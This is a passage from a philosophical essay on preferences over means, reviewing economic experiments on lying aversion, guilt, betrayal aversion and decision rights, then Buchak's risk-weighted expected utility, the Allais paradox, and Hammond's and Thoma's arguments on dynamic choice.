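To find out whether real people have preferences over means, economists run experiments in which subjects can get the same money in different ways. The way they get it often makes a large difference to their choices, which it wouldn't if they cared only about how much they and the other players end up with. The results are hard to interpret, though, because a lie or a betrayal has effects besides the payoffs, and experimenters can't hold all of them fixed.

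### Taking a dollar and lying for it

In *Deception*, Gneezy (2005) studied a game between a sender and a receiver. Only the sender knows what options A and B would pay each of them. She claims that one option will earn the receiver more money than the other, and he then picks an option. In every version of the game, A pays him more and B pays her more, so she lies if she says B will earn him more.

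Some senders may tell the truth just because they don't want to take money from a stranger. Gneezy therefore also ran a "dictator" version, in which one player chooses between A and B and the other has no say. In the lying game, receivers followed the message about 80% of the time, and senders expected them to follow it about that often. To match this, a dictator's choice took effect with a probability of 80%. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, set out the results:

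| Option A (sender, receiver) | Option B (sender, receiver) | Senders who lied | Dictators who chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% | 66% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% | 42% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% | 91% |

In each row, far more people took option B when they could simply choose it than when they had to lie to get it. The gaps are 30, 25 and 39 percentage points. Gneezy concluded that people care about others and are also averse to lying.

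Some senders may have told the truth to get option B, expecting the receiver to do the opposite of what they recommended, but this can't explain most of the gap. Suppose that a fifth of senders expected this, whichever option they wanted, and that nobody minded lying. In the first row, 80% of the 66% who want B and 20% of the 34% who want A would lie, or about 60% of all senders. The same calculation gives about 45% for the second row and 75% for the third. The actual rates of lying are much lower.

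### A price for lying, or a refusal to lie

When the lie would cost the receiver $10 instead of $1, with the sender's gain still at $1, the share of liars fell from 36% to 17%. Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, showed that Gneezy's data fit a much simpler hypothesis than individual weighing, namely that some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome of lying to the outcome of telling the truth. The drop therefore doesn't establish that each sender weighs the lie against its results, much as our candidate gives honesty a value *d* and smears when the gain is larger.

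The dictators' choices show that fewer people want option B when the receiver loses more by it. On this hypothesis, that is the only reason fewer people lie. If 53% of people are willing to lie, and they are as likely as anyone else to want B, we should expect 53% of 66%, or about 35%, to lie in the first row, about 22% in the second and about 48% in the third. The observed rates were 36%, 17% and 52%. Hurkens and Kartik also ran new experiments similar to Gneezy's. They again found an aversion to lying and again could not reject the two-type hypothesis.

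If the hypothesis is true, nobody in the experiment weighs honesty against money. The people who never lie treat honesty as a side constraint, and the others care only about who gets how much, so they have no preference over means. A theorist who looked only at the group averages might still estimate a *d*, because the number of lies changes with the payoffs. But that estimate would reflect how many people want option B and would not describe any individual.

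However, failing to reject a hypothesis is only weak support for it. Dividing the share who lied by the share who wanted B gives 40% in the second row and 57% in the third. The receiver loses $10 in both, but the sender gains $1 in the second and $10 in the third. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if some people lie only when they gain enough. Also, no sender was offered more than $10, which makes the results weak evidence that some people would never lie. A sender who wouldn't lie for $10 might lie for $10,000, and the two-type hypothesis would then be true only of small stakes. Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, ran a different experiment and rejected the division into two types. They found that the strength of the preference for truthfulness varies between people, and between situations for the same person.

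### Private dice

Another kind of experiment has no receiver. Each participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and is paid that amount. No one can catch an individual lying, but the experimenter can compare a whole group's reports with what fair dice would produce. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines data from 90 studies of this kind, some with coins instead of dice, covering 429 treatments and more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries.

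The scale for reports runs from −1, for the lowest-paying result, to +1, for the highest. An honest group would average 0, and a group that cared only about money would average 1. The actual average was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. With a die that pays a dollar a point, that is an average report of about $4.09, compared with $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone cared only about money. No country's average was much above 0.5.

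The possible gain ranged from a few cents to $50, yet Abeler and colleagues found that people reported in much the same way throughout. If each person had a fixed price for lying, we would expect more lies at $50 than at ten cents. This seems to favour Hurkens and Kartik, whose honest people are unmoved by money. (The comparison is mostly between different groups of people in different studies, so it can't tell us what any one of them would do if the stakes rose.)

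Other findings fit badly with the division of people into two types, those who never lie and those who tell whatever lie pays best. If 53% of participants always claimed the top result and everyone else told the truth, the average would be 0.53, more than twice the actual figure. In experiments where people reported many coin flips, fewer than one in twenty claimed the winning side every time. And in almost every study with a six-sided die, people reported a five more often than a fair die would land on it. Some of them were lying, but for less than the full amount, which makes little sense for either type.

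The fives make sense if people also want to look honest, since a six invites suspicion. Someone who tells the truth only to protect her reputation has a derived preference for it. But a concern with appearances alone doesn't seem to be enough. Abeler and colleagues listed many possible explanations, identified where the predictions differ, and ran new experiments to test them. They concluded that the main motives are preferences for being honest and for being seen as honest.

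How much people mind lying may also depend on whether they think others lie. *Is Dishonesty Contagious?* (Innes and Mitra, 2012) reports experiments modelled on Gneezy's in Arizona, California and India. People who believed their peers were mostly untruthful were more likely to lie. A candidate who responds this way might refuse to smear an opponent in a clean race but do it readily in a dirty one.

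### Guilt and what the other person expected

In Gneezy's game, the receiver knew nothing about the amounts at stake, so a sender had little reason to worry about what he would think of her. She might still have felt guilty about letting him down. Battigalli and colleagues propose that a person suffers from guilt to the extent that she believes the other player gets less than he expected. Her utility is:

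u₁ = π₁ − θ·max(0, E₂ − π₂)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the amounts of money the two players get, E₂ is the amount the receiver expected, and θ measures how sensitive the sender is to guilt. The formula has no term for lying, so the sender avoids lies only because they lead to disappointment.

Suppose she thinks the receiver expects $9. In the first version of the game, lying gains her $1 and leaves him with $5 instead of $6, so his disappointment grows by $1. She lies if θ is below 1. In the second, lying still gains her $1 but leaves him with $5 instead of $15, so his disappointment grows from nothing to $4. She lies only if θ is below 0.25. In the third, lying gains her $10 for the same $4 of disappointment, so she lies if θ is below 2.5. The theory therefore predicts the fewest lies in the second version and the most in the third, which is what Gneezy found.

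The theory can also explain some lies people tell without remorse. Battigalli and colleagues quote the poker player Phil Hellmuth, who lied to another player, Johnny Chan, about a hand he had just played. Hellmuth says he never lies outside poker. On their account, Chan expects such lies, so Hellmuth doesn't let him down. But someone who dislikes lying in itself could also tell such a lie without remorse if he thinks, as Hellmuth does, that lying about one's hand is part of bluffing.

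The guilt theory has more trouble explaining the dictators' choices. If the other player expects $9 in either game, a dictator who takes option B disappoints him as much as a liar does. Guilt alone would then lead to as many lies as direct choices of B. Battigalli and colleagues suggest that some senders also dislike lying in itself, and that receivers, who know there are such people, expect more money than the passive players in the dictator game. A sender who doesn't mind lying would then feel guiltier about letting a receiver down. This could well be right, but it explains the gap by assuming that at least some people dislike lying in itself, which is the preference that guilt was supposed to replace as an explanation. Guilt also doesn't obviously apply to the dice, where there is no other player to disappoint.

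Ordinary game theory attaches payoffs only to the end points of a game, so it can't represent this kind of guilt, which makes the same end point worse for a player if the other player expected more. In 1989 John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed psychological game theory, which lets a player's utility depend on what people believe as well as on where the game ends.

We can't simply write "and Bob is disappointed" into the outcome, because Bob's disappointment depends on what he expected Ann to do, and what Ann will do depends on how disappointed he would be. Suppose Ann can keep $10 or split it evenly with Bob, and her θ is 1.5. If Bob thinks there is a probability *p* that she will split the money, he expects 5*p* dollars. Keeping it all is worth 10 − 1.5·5*p* = 10 − 7.5*p* to her, and splitting it is worth 5. If she knows what he expects, she splits the money when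 *p* is above two-thirds and keeps it when *p* is below. So whether Bob is sure that she will split it or sure that she won't, he turns out to be right. Only Ann has a move here, so in an ordinary game we could work out her best choice without knowing what Bob expects.

Ann's preference for sharing is still derived, because it depends on how Bob will feel. With belief-dependent payoffs, the classical theorist can therefore explain many experiments without assuming that people have substantive preferences over means. But he has to give up the assumption that an outcome is only a list of who gets what.

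### When someone else chooses the means

In other experiments, people respond to how another person produced a result. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide some money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) kept an offer the same and varied the proposer's alternative. An offer of $2 out of $10 looks greedy if the proposer's only alternative was an even split, but kind if it was to keep all $10.

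A responder who cared only about money would accept $2 in both cases. One who also disliked inequality might reject it, but should be equally ready to do so in both cases, because the division is the same. Falk and colleagues found that responders rejected identical offers at systematically different rates depending on the proposer's alternatives. According to Falk and Fischbacher's *A theory of reciprocity*, responders rejected an offer more often when the proposer could have made a friendlier one.

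Falk and Fischbacher also describe an experiment in which a random device sometimes made the first mover's choice. When the device chose, people rewarded and punished much less than when the first mover did, but most still did so to some degree. So they seem to care about both the division and how it came about.

Brandts and Charness, in *Truth or Consequences*, found a similar response to lies. In their game, one player sends a message about what he intends to do, both players make their moves, and the receiver can then pay to punish or reward the sender. The same payoffs can follow a true message or a false one. When a sender had acted unfavourably to the receiver, the receiver was more than twice as likely to punish him if he had also lied.

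These experiments rule out a theory in which people's ends concern only the final amounts, but they don't show a preference over one's *own* means. The responder who turns down $2 may be using the most effective means she has of punishing greed. Deciding whether to trust someone is closer to the candidate's problem, because it is a choice about what to rely on in pursuing one's own ends.

*Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) compared relying on a person with relying on luck. A decision maker could take $10 for certain or risk getting either $15 or $8. In the trust game, another player, the trustee, decided which. She would get $15 if she gave him $15, and $22 if she gave him $8, so she had a reason to betray him. The "risky dictator" game had the same payoffs for both players, but a draw of marbles from an urn decided the result. A third version used the urn but had no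 second player. The study had 145 participants at Harvard Business School, and each played anonymously and only once.

People may refuse to trust because they think others are untrustworthy. To remove this factor, Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each decision maker how high the probability of getting $15 rather than $8 would have to be for him to risk giving up a certain $10. If the actual probability was at least as high as his answer, he took the risk, and if it was lower, he got the $10. He therefore had no reason to misstate his minimum. Someone who cared only about his own average winnings would answer (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or about 29%.

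The average minimum was 37% with the urn and no second player, 32% in the risky dictator game, and 54% in the trust game. The medians were 30%, 29% and 50%. Only 9 of the 31 trustees (29%) turned out to be trustworthy. We can roughly estimate the difference in dollars. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount, except that the $8 he gets from the bad result may feel like more or less than $8. If he is indifferent at 32%, the bad result is worth about $7.65 to him, and if he is indifferent at 54%, it is worth about $4.13. Being betrayed would then be as bad for him as losing roughly another $3.50.

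*Betrayal Aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, reports the same kind of comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. People generally required better odds to rely on a person than to rely on chance. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge a weakness in the method, which is that people may respond differently when asked for the minimum odds they would accept than when given an ordinary choice. Someone might say "75%" in the trust game because he thinks people ought to be that trustworthy.

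A classical theorist can accept the finding fairly easily, because the hurt of betrayal is a further consequence of having trusted someone. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's own model works this way. It assigns the $8 payoff a lower utility when it comes from a trustee than when it comes from the urn, and leaves the expected utility formula unchanged.

### Paying to decide for oneself

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested whether people value making a decision apart from what they get by making it. Each subject could make a decision herself or delegate it to another participant, and she stated the least favourable terms on which she would delegate. At those terms, she should be indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. Each option gave her a different lottery over payoffs, and the experimenters later asked her to value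 the two lotteries with no decision to keep or delegate.

A subject who cared only about the payoffs would value the lotteries equally. Most subjects put a higher value on the lottery that came with delegating, so they had been willing to accept a worse lottery to keep the decision. This is a preference about the subject's own means, and it outweighs a difference in effectiveness if effectiveness is measured by payoffs alone. A defender of the classical view will say that deciding for oneself is an end. As with honest campaigning, that is more plausible for someone who would seek out decisions than for someone who only objects to losing one.

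### Self-image, and whether the subjects are mistaken

An experimenter can make choices anonymous, play the game only once and hide the dice, but he can't keep participants from knowing whether they lied. A classical theorist can therefore always suggest that a participant who tells the truth does so to keep thinking well of herself. For some people this is surely correct. We could test it in a thought experiment by offering her a pill to take after lying, which would make her forget the lie and remember telling the truth. If she would lie when offered the pill, she was protecting her self-image, but if she would still refuse, she cares about something else. No experiment described here distinguishes between these motives.

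The explanation also assumes that she already thinks there is something wrong with lying, or at least with being a liar. If she were indifferent between a lie and an equally effective truth, lying would not lower her opinion of herself, and she would have no bad feeling to avoid. So when self-image does affect her choice, it may be because she has a view about means that the theorist has not yet explained.

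Those who think that people *should not* have such preferences can still say that the subjects chose badly. The simplest explanation would be that the subjects were confused, but some evidence counts against this. Bohnet and Zeckhauser made every decision maker answer test questions correctly before continuing. In the dice and coin experiments, people who reported up to 60 times did not, on average, lie more as they gained experience. Neither finding shows that the preference is rational, because people can persist in a mistake they know how to avoid. If a sender gives up a dollar to avoid a lie, we can't call her choice a mistake until we know whether honesty is worth a dollar by her own standards, and the payoffs in the experiment don't measure that.

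## Is an attitude to risk a preference over means, and does it cost the agent anything?

The people who gave up a dollar to avoid a lie may have wanted honesty as well as money. Thoma's Cookie Monster is a simpler case because it wants only cookies. Thoma argues in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* that either choice, keeping its 40 cookies or tossing a coin for 100, seems compatible with instrumental rationality.

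The Cookie Monster would be as glad of the hundredth cookie as of the first, but that doesn't settle how it should weigh an even chance of 60 more cookies against an even chance of 40 fewer. An expected utility theorist will object that the toss yields 50 cookies on average, which is more than 40. But the Cookie Monster will toss only once, and it can't end up with 50. Taking the average is one way to weigh the two chances, and the theorist still has to argue that it is the only rational way.

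The usual reply is that if the Cookie Monster keeps its 40 cookies, the later cookies must matter less to it than the earlier ones. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, describes two people who would both rather have $50 than an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something. In expected utility theory, both preferences have to come from a utility function that flattens as the money increases, which seems right for Alice but wrong for Bob.

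Some theorists hold that utility is only a number we construct from people's choices. On their view, Bob's report of how much he would enjoy the money can't show that we have his utilities wrong. To convince them, Buchak needs examples of choices that no assignment of utilities can fit.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. Someone will draw one ticket at random from a hundred numbered 1 to 100. You first choose between lotteries A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

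| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people choose B over A, because B makes them millionaires for certain and A might leave them with nothing. They also choose C over D, because they will probably win nothing either way and a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million.

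Suppose an expected utility maximiser makes both choices. Since she prefers B to A:

u($1m) > 0.89·u($1m) + 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0)

Subtracting 0.89·u($1m) from each side gives:

0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0)

Since she prefers C to D:

0.10·u($5m) + 0.90·u($0) > 0.11·u($1m) + 0.89·u($0)

Subtracting 0.89·u($0) from each side gives:

0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0) > 0.11·u($1m)

The two results contradict each other, so no utilities for these three amounts of money fit both choices.

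These choices violate separability, the requirement that what happens in one state of the world contribute to a prospect's value independently of what happens in the others. In Savage's theory, this requirement takes the form of the *sure-thing principle*. If exactly one of two events will occur, and you like one act at least as much as another given each event, you must like it at least as much when you don't know which will occur. Thoma's example is a choice between cycling to work and taking the train. If you prefer the train when it rains and like the two equally when it is dry, you should prefer the train when you don't know whether it will rain.

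In the table, tickets 1–89 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. So your choice in each pair should depend only on tickets 90–100. For those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so you should choose B if and only if you choose D.

The obvious argument for separability is that only one ticket will come up. If it is one of the first 89, your choice won't have mattered, so it seems you should ignore those tickets when you choose. But what those tickets pay affects what you are risking. In the first choice they pay $1 million, so only ticket 100 could leave you with nothing, and you can remove that possibility by choosing B. In the second choice, you could end up with nothing whichever option you choose. Someone who cares about being certain of a prize is considering the lottery as a whole, which separability does not allow.

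The review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists three possible responses to people who choose B and C: calling them irrational, redescribing the outcomes so that their choices fit the theory, or rejecting the theory. Buchak rejects the theory.

### Buchak's third ingredient

In Buchak's view, an agent who knows what she wants and what is likely to happen still has to judge how much risk of something worse to accept in exchange for a chance of something better. Buchak represents this judgment by a function *r*, which maps each probability to the weight the agent gives it.

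For a gamble with a worse result x₁ and a better result x₂, where p is the probability of the better one, the risk-weighted expected utility is:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

The agent starts with the worst she could get and adds the possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of that improvement. An expected utility maximiser would multiply it by p instead. The function r must never fall as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, we have ordinary expected utility.

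Suppose r(p) = p². An even chance then gets a weight of 0.25, so the coin toss is worth 0 + 0.25·100 = 25 to the Cookie Monster, and it keeps its 40 cookies. It would be indifferent if r(½) were 0.4 and would toss the coin if r(½) were higher. None of this requires the Cookie Monster to like the hundredth cookie less than the first.

If there are more than two possible results, the agent climbs from the worst to the best one step at a time. She multiplies each step by the weight of the probability of getting *at least* that far. Take a gamble that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. For someone who values money in proportion to its amount, with r(p) = p², it is worth 1 + (½)²·1 + (¼)²·2 = 1.375. Its ordinary expected value is 2. (With this particular r, the value of a gamble is what you would get on average if you played it twice and could keep only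 the worse result.)

Now let u($0) = 0, u($1m) = 1 and u($5m) = 2. In the first Allais choice, A gives a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of going on to $5 million:

REU(A) = 0.99²·1 + 0.10²·1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901

REU(B) = 1

In the second:

REU(C) = 0.10²·2 = 0.02

REU(D) = 0.11²·1 = 0.0121

So she chooses B and C, as many people do. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose A over B, valuing them at 1.09 and 1, and C over D, valuing them at 0.20 and 0.11.

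The function gives this result because it gives some percentage points more weight than others. Raising the chance from 10% to 11% adds 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, more than nine times as much. Buchak shows that an agent can have both Allais preferences only if the last percentage point has the greater weight.

She also draws on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin (2000) about small bets. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, no matter how rich they were. If they maximise expected utility and their utility function never curves upwards, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining *any* amount, which hardly anyone would do. Buchak's theory allows someone to refuse the small bet but accept some of the large ones. If utility is proportional to money and r(½) = 0.45, the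 small bet is worth −100 + 0.45·210 = −5.5, so this person refuses it. But they will accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining anything above about $1,222.

Buchak's formula belongs to a family of theories that economists developed in the 1980s, among them John Quiggin's anticipated utility. She wants to keep an agent's beliefs separate from the weights the agent gives them, because a cautious person needn't think bad results more likely than other people do. She takes r to measure how an agent "structures the realization of his aims", and denies that it represents a desire for less risk.

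### What kind of preference this is

If Buchak is right, an agent's ends and beliefs don't determine how she should rank her means. That would be a large concession for a classical theorist, but it wouldn't give our political candidate a reason to prefer an honest campaign to a smear. If each has a 65% chance of winning, both are worth r(0.65) to her. If the honest campaign has a 60% chance and the smear 70%, then with r(p) = p² they are worth 0.36 and 0.49, and any other r that keeps rising with p would also favour the smear. Buchak's agents obey the indifference condition. They can prefer one means to another because of how its possible results are spread, but not because of what they would be doing.

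Suppose the leader who wants only council seats must choose between a safe campaign that will win her party 40 seats and a daring one that is equally likely to win 100 or none. If we measure effectiveness by the average number of seats, the daring campaign is more effective because it averages 50, and in preferring the safe one she lets something outweigh that difference. But Buchak measures a gamble's effectiveness for this agent by its risk-weighted value, and by that measure the safe campaign she prefers is the more effective means. Whether her preference is a substantive preference over means therefore depends on the measure, and her desire for seats doesn't determine which measure to use.

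Thoma reports a rival account from H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, who hold that people can value *chances* for their own sake, and that the value of a chance need not rise in proportion to its probability. On this view, the leader wants both seats and a high chance of a decent result. Her attitude to risk is then part of what she wants, and her preference for the safe campaign is derived. Buchak's account seems better for an agent like the Cookie Monster, which cares only about cookies, while Stefánsson and Bradley's seems better for someone who is glad to have had a lottery ticket even after it loses.

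Jean Hampton had already made a similar criticism of expected utility theory. In *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason* (1994), she contrasts two readings of the theory. David Gauthier and others read it as putting into practice the idea that reason's only role is instrumental, while Savage's work suggests that it is a formal, not an instrumental, description of reasoning. In *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (1998), Hampton argues that the theory fails as an account of instrumental reasoning when we have many preferences to satisfy. People consistently violate its axioms, and some of the violations seem perfectly reasonable. She concludes that the theory is "too consequentialist" in structure.

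Hampton's complaint can be read as an objection to separability rather than to means–end reasoning itself. Expected utility theorists value the consequences in each state separately and then add them up. Certainty is a property of the whole prospect, not a consequence in any one state, so it can't affect the sum unless someone includes it in the outcomes. Yet an agent who cares about certainty still chooses based on what her act may bring about.

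### One bet or a hundred

A cautious agent might do badly by her own standards even if her ends permit caution. The economist Paul Samuelson raised a version of this worry in 1963. He had offered a colleague a bet on a fair coin, to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused but said he would accept a hundred such bets together, which Samuelson thought inconsistent.

Thalos (2017), in *Expectational v. Instrumental Reasoning*, defends Samuelson's colleague. She objects that Samuelson's proof assumes he can stop after any toss, whereas he may have been offering to commit to all hundred. Her objection doesn't justify his choice if he maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could bring him to. Each further toss then lowers his expected utility or leaves it the same, whether or not he can stop.

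But he may not be an expected utility maximiser. Suppose he values money in proportion to its amount and weights probabilities by r(p) = p². One bet is worth −100 + 0.25·300 = −$25 to him, so he refuses it. The package of a hundred is worth about $4,150 to him. It pays $5,000 on average, and the chance of losing money is less than one in a thousand. So on Buchak's theory, it makes sense for him to refuse the single bet and accept the package.

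If he has to take the bets one at a time, he will refuse the last one, because a single bet is worth −$25 to him however much he has won. Knowing this, he will treat the ninety-ninth as the last he could play and refuse that too. By the same reasoning he refuses all hundred and ends up with nothing, even though he valued the package at $4,150. Theorists call this *sophisticated* choice, because he predicts his own later choices and chooses now the best course they leave open.

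Thalos thinks the difficulty is general. In her view, neither expected utility theorists nor rivals such as Buchak adequately explain what makes something a means to an end, because they evaluate each decision apart from the agent's other decisions. Someone thinking of skipping a night's toothbrushing, for example, should consider how it will affect future brushing. This objection to Buchak seems too quick, since an agent can apply the risk-weighted formula to a whole plan as easily as to a single bet. But the formula doesn't determine whether she should evaluate the plan once at the outset or evaluate what is left of it at every step. The two methods agree for an expected utility maximiser whose tastes don't change, but they can disagree for a cautious agent of Buchak's kind, and the main argument against such an agent starts from that disagreement.

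### Hammond's argument

Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, reviews an argument he had published in 1988. He observes that decision theorists usually treat a series of choices as one choice of a complete strategy, made at the start, although people can change their minds as they go along. He therefore begins with decision trees, in which the agent chooses at some points and chance decides at others. His examples are ethical decisions, but the argument applies to any. He asks three things of a theory of choice:

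1. *Unrestricted domain*. The theory must cover every finite decision tree.
2. *Consistency*. What the agent should do at a given point must be the same whether we treat that point as part of a larger tree or as the start of a new one.
3. *Consequentialism*. If two trees make the same prospects available, the agent's choices should lead to the same prospects in both, however the trees arrange the choices.

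To see how these rule out the Allais preferences, suppose you learn whether the ticket is one of the first 89 before you choose anything. If it is, you receive a fixed amount *x*. If it isn't, you choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble on the remaining eleven tickets, with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. By the second requirement, your choice then can't depend on *x*, because *x* is no longer possible and the rest of the tree is the same whatever *x* was. By the third, you should end up with the same prospect as if you had chosen your whole strategy in advance, so your choice in advance can't depend on *x* either. That choice is between A and B when *x* is $1 million and between C and D when *x* is $0, so you must choose B if and only if you choose D.

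Hammond shows in general that anyone who meets all three requirements ranks prospects in a complete and transitive order that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. If we also assume that small changes in probability don't cause sudden jumps in behaviour, she must maximise expected utility. Without that assumption, the three requirements also allow an agent to give one consequence absolute priority, like the candidate who compares how honest her options are before considering her chances of office.

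The second requirement looks hard to deny, and Hammond calls it "almost tautological", since an agent who has reached a point in the tree faces only what comes after it. The third is close to the indifference condition, but it applies to whole sets of options. Hammond knows that many philosophers reject it because they think things other than consequences matter. He replies that if something else matters, we should count it as a consequence, and he accepts that this can turn his principle into a tautology. He says the principle has content only once we have settled what counts as a consequence.

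A defender of the Allais preferences can use this reply against Hammond's argument. If "having nothing after a risk of nothing" and "having nothing after giving up a sure million" are different consequences, the two trees no longer offer the same consequences after the first draw, and the argument doesn't apply. It still works against an agent who says that money is the only consequence she cares about and chooses B and C anyway.

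### Frieda changes course

Thoma calls such an agent Frieda. Frieda cares only about money when she evaluates outcomes, and she prefers B to A and C to D. At the point where one of the last eleven tickets is sure to come up, she strictly prefers the certain million to the gamble. (She is more cautious there than the agent with r(p) = p², for whom the gamble would be worth (10/11)²·2, or about 1.65. We get Frieda's preferences if r(p) is 0.4·p up to a probability of 95% and then climbs steeply to 1.)

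If Frieda reaches her choice, she takes the certain million whether the first 89 tickets pay $1 million or nothing. When they pay $1 million, she has followed strategy B, which she preferred at the outset. When they pay nothing, she has followed D, although she preferred C at the outset. In the second case she violates Hammond's third requirement, because she ends up with a different prospect from the one she would have chosen in advance.

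Mark Machina, an economist who defends non-separable preferences, thinks an agent of this kind should treat the two situations differently, because Frieda has come through an 89% risk of getting nothing in one and missed an 89% chance of a million in the other. Machina says that a risk someone has borne, even if nothing came of it, is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than irrelevant. We might compare the mother who gave her children a fair toss and sees no reason to toss again. If Frieda cares about the risks she has already run, she will take the gamble in the second problem and so carry out C. She then meets Hammond's third requirement but violates his second.

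This is plausible for the mother, since Ben did have his chance, but harder to believe about someone who cares only about money. When Frieda reaches her choice, the first 89 tickets can't make her richer or poorer, so it would be natural for her to ignore them.

### Paying to tie one's own hands

Frieda ends up doing something that she would have advised against at the beginning, but it isn't obvious that she is worse off. The argument is stronger if, before the draw, someone offers her a chance to commit to C for a small fee, ε.

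Frieda makes a sophisticated choice. She foresees that if she doesn't commit herself, she will take the certain million later and so carry out D. With the function just described, C is worth 0.4·0.10·2 = 0.08 to her and D is worth 0.4·0.11·1 = 0.044. She will therefore pay any fee that lowers her utility by less than 0.036 whichever ticket comes up. Compare what she gets with what she would have got by keeping her money and taking the gamble when the time came:

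| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee and commit to C | $0 − ε | $5 million − ε | $0 − ε |
| Pay nothing and take the gamble | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Whichever ticket comes up, Frieda is poorer by ε. Her choices taken together violate *state-wise dominance*, although no single choice does. This principle says that you should prefer one option to another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. Nearly everyone accepts it, including Buchak and most other critics of expected utility theory.

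The agent with r(p) = p² has the same problem in the *first* Allais problem. She prefers B at the outset, but she foresees that she will later take the gamble and so carry out A. Since B is worth 1 to her and A 0.9901, she would give up as much as 0.0099 to commit herself to a million that she could have had for nothing. So the problem doesn't depend on Frieda's unusual caution. Thoma notes that a dynamic problem of this general kind can arise for any preferences that violate separability.

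Teddy Seidenfeld denies that the loss shows that Frieda is irrational. He argues that keeping the money and taking the gamble is not an option for her, because she knows that if she doesn't pay, she will choose the certain million. Her real alternatives are therefore C with the fee and D without it. D does not dominate C with the fee, which pays far more on tickets 90–99. On his account, Frieda is no more irrational than someone who leaves her credit card at home because she knows she would overspend with it.

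But only Frieda's own preference at the time prevents her from taking the gamble. If she could rationally choose against that preference, she could take the cheaper course after all. Seidenfeld's argument therefore works only if rationality requires her to follow her preference at every point. Thoma asks where that requirement comes from, and her answer creates a dilemma for Frieda's critics.

### Thoma's dilemma

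An agent is instrumentally irrational when she fails to take good means to her ends, so before we criticise Frieda on these grounds we have to know which of her attitudes determine her ends. Thoma considers both the possibility that Frieda's attitudes to prospects help determine them and the possibility that only her attitudes to outcomes do.

In the first case, Frieda's ends at any moment include having the prospect she most prefers *among those still open*, and each thing she does serves her ends when she does it. She is right to take the certain million when she reaches her choice, because her preference for C over D concerned prospects that are no longer open. The only end she fails to serve by going against it is one she used to have. She is also right to pay the fee, because it gets her the best prospect she can expect at the time.

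Alternatively, her end may be to satisfy her preference among the prospects that were open *at the outset*, which is roughly Machina's idea. Then she should take the gamble and carry out C, and again she does nothing wrong. Hammond needs her both to follow her current preference among the open prospects and to carry out the strategy she preferred at the start, but each view of her ends supports only one of these demands. If her ends include both kinds of prospect, they conflict and she has to find a compromise. She doesn't have to change her preferences to remove the conflict, just as someone who wants both a career and a quiet life doesn't have to stop wanting one of them.

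Now suppose that only outcomes count, so that Frieda wants money and prospects are just ways of getting it. Paying the fee is then a real failure, because it makes her poorer whatever happens. But she doesn't need to follow her preferences over prospects, since they don't fix her ends. Wanting more money doesn't settle whether she should take a certain million or a 10/11 chance of five million, just as wanting cookies didn't settle whether the Cookie Monster should toss. Both options are permissible. So she can refuse to pay the fee and later take the gamble against her preference. This would be *resolute choice*, which means adopting the best plan at the outset and carrying it out. Or she can refuse to pay and later take the certain million. She then ends up with D, which no other course of action open to her dominates. Either way she avoids the sure loss and keeps her attitude to risk.

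(A less far-sighted Frieda would avoid it too. If she wrongly expected to take the gamble later, she would see no need to pay anyone to make her do it.)

Thoma concludes that no single view of Frieda's ends supports the whole argument. If her ends include attitudes to prospects, we can't show that she has made a mistake. If they don't, we can, but she could correct it without adopting separable preferences.

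### The price of letting prospects count

The first horn has a serious drawback for Frieda's defenders, because taking it means giving up state-wise dominance as well as separability. In one of Thoma's examples, someone strongly wants to know in advance what she will get. She prefers 40 cookies for certain to a coin toss that would give her 45 or 50, even though she would get more cookies from the toss however the coin landed. If this desire helps to fix her ends, her choice serves them well. In the other example, someone tosses a coin to decide which of two friends will get some candy. She could add extra candy, without giving anything up, if the friend on the left wins, but she declines because she wants both friends to have a chance at an equally good result.

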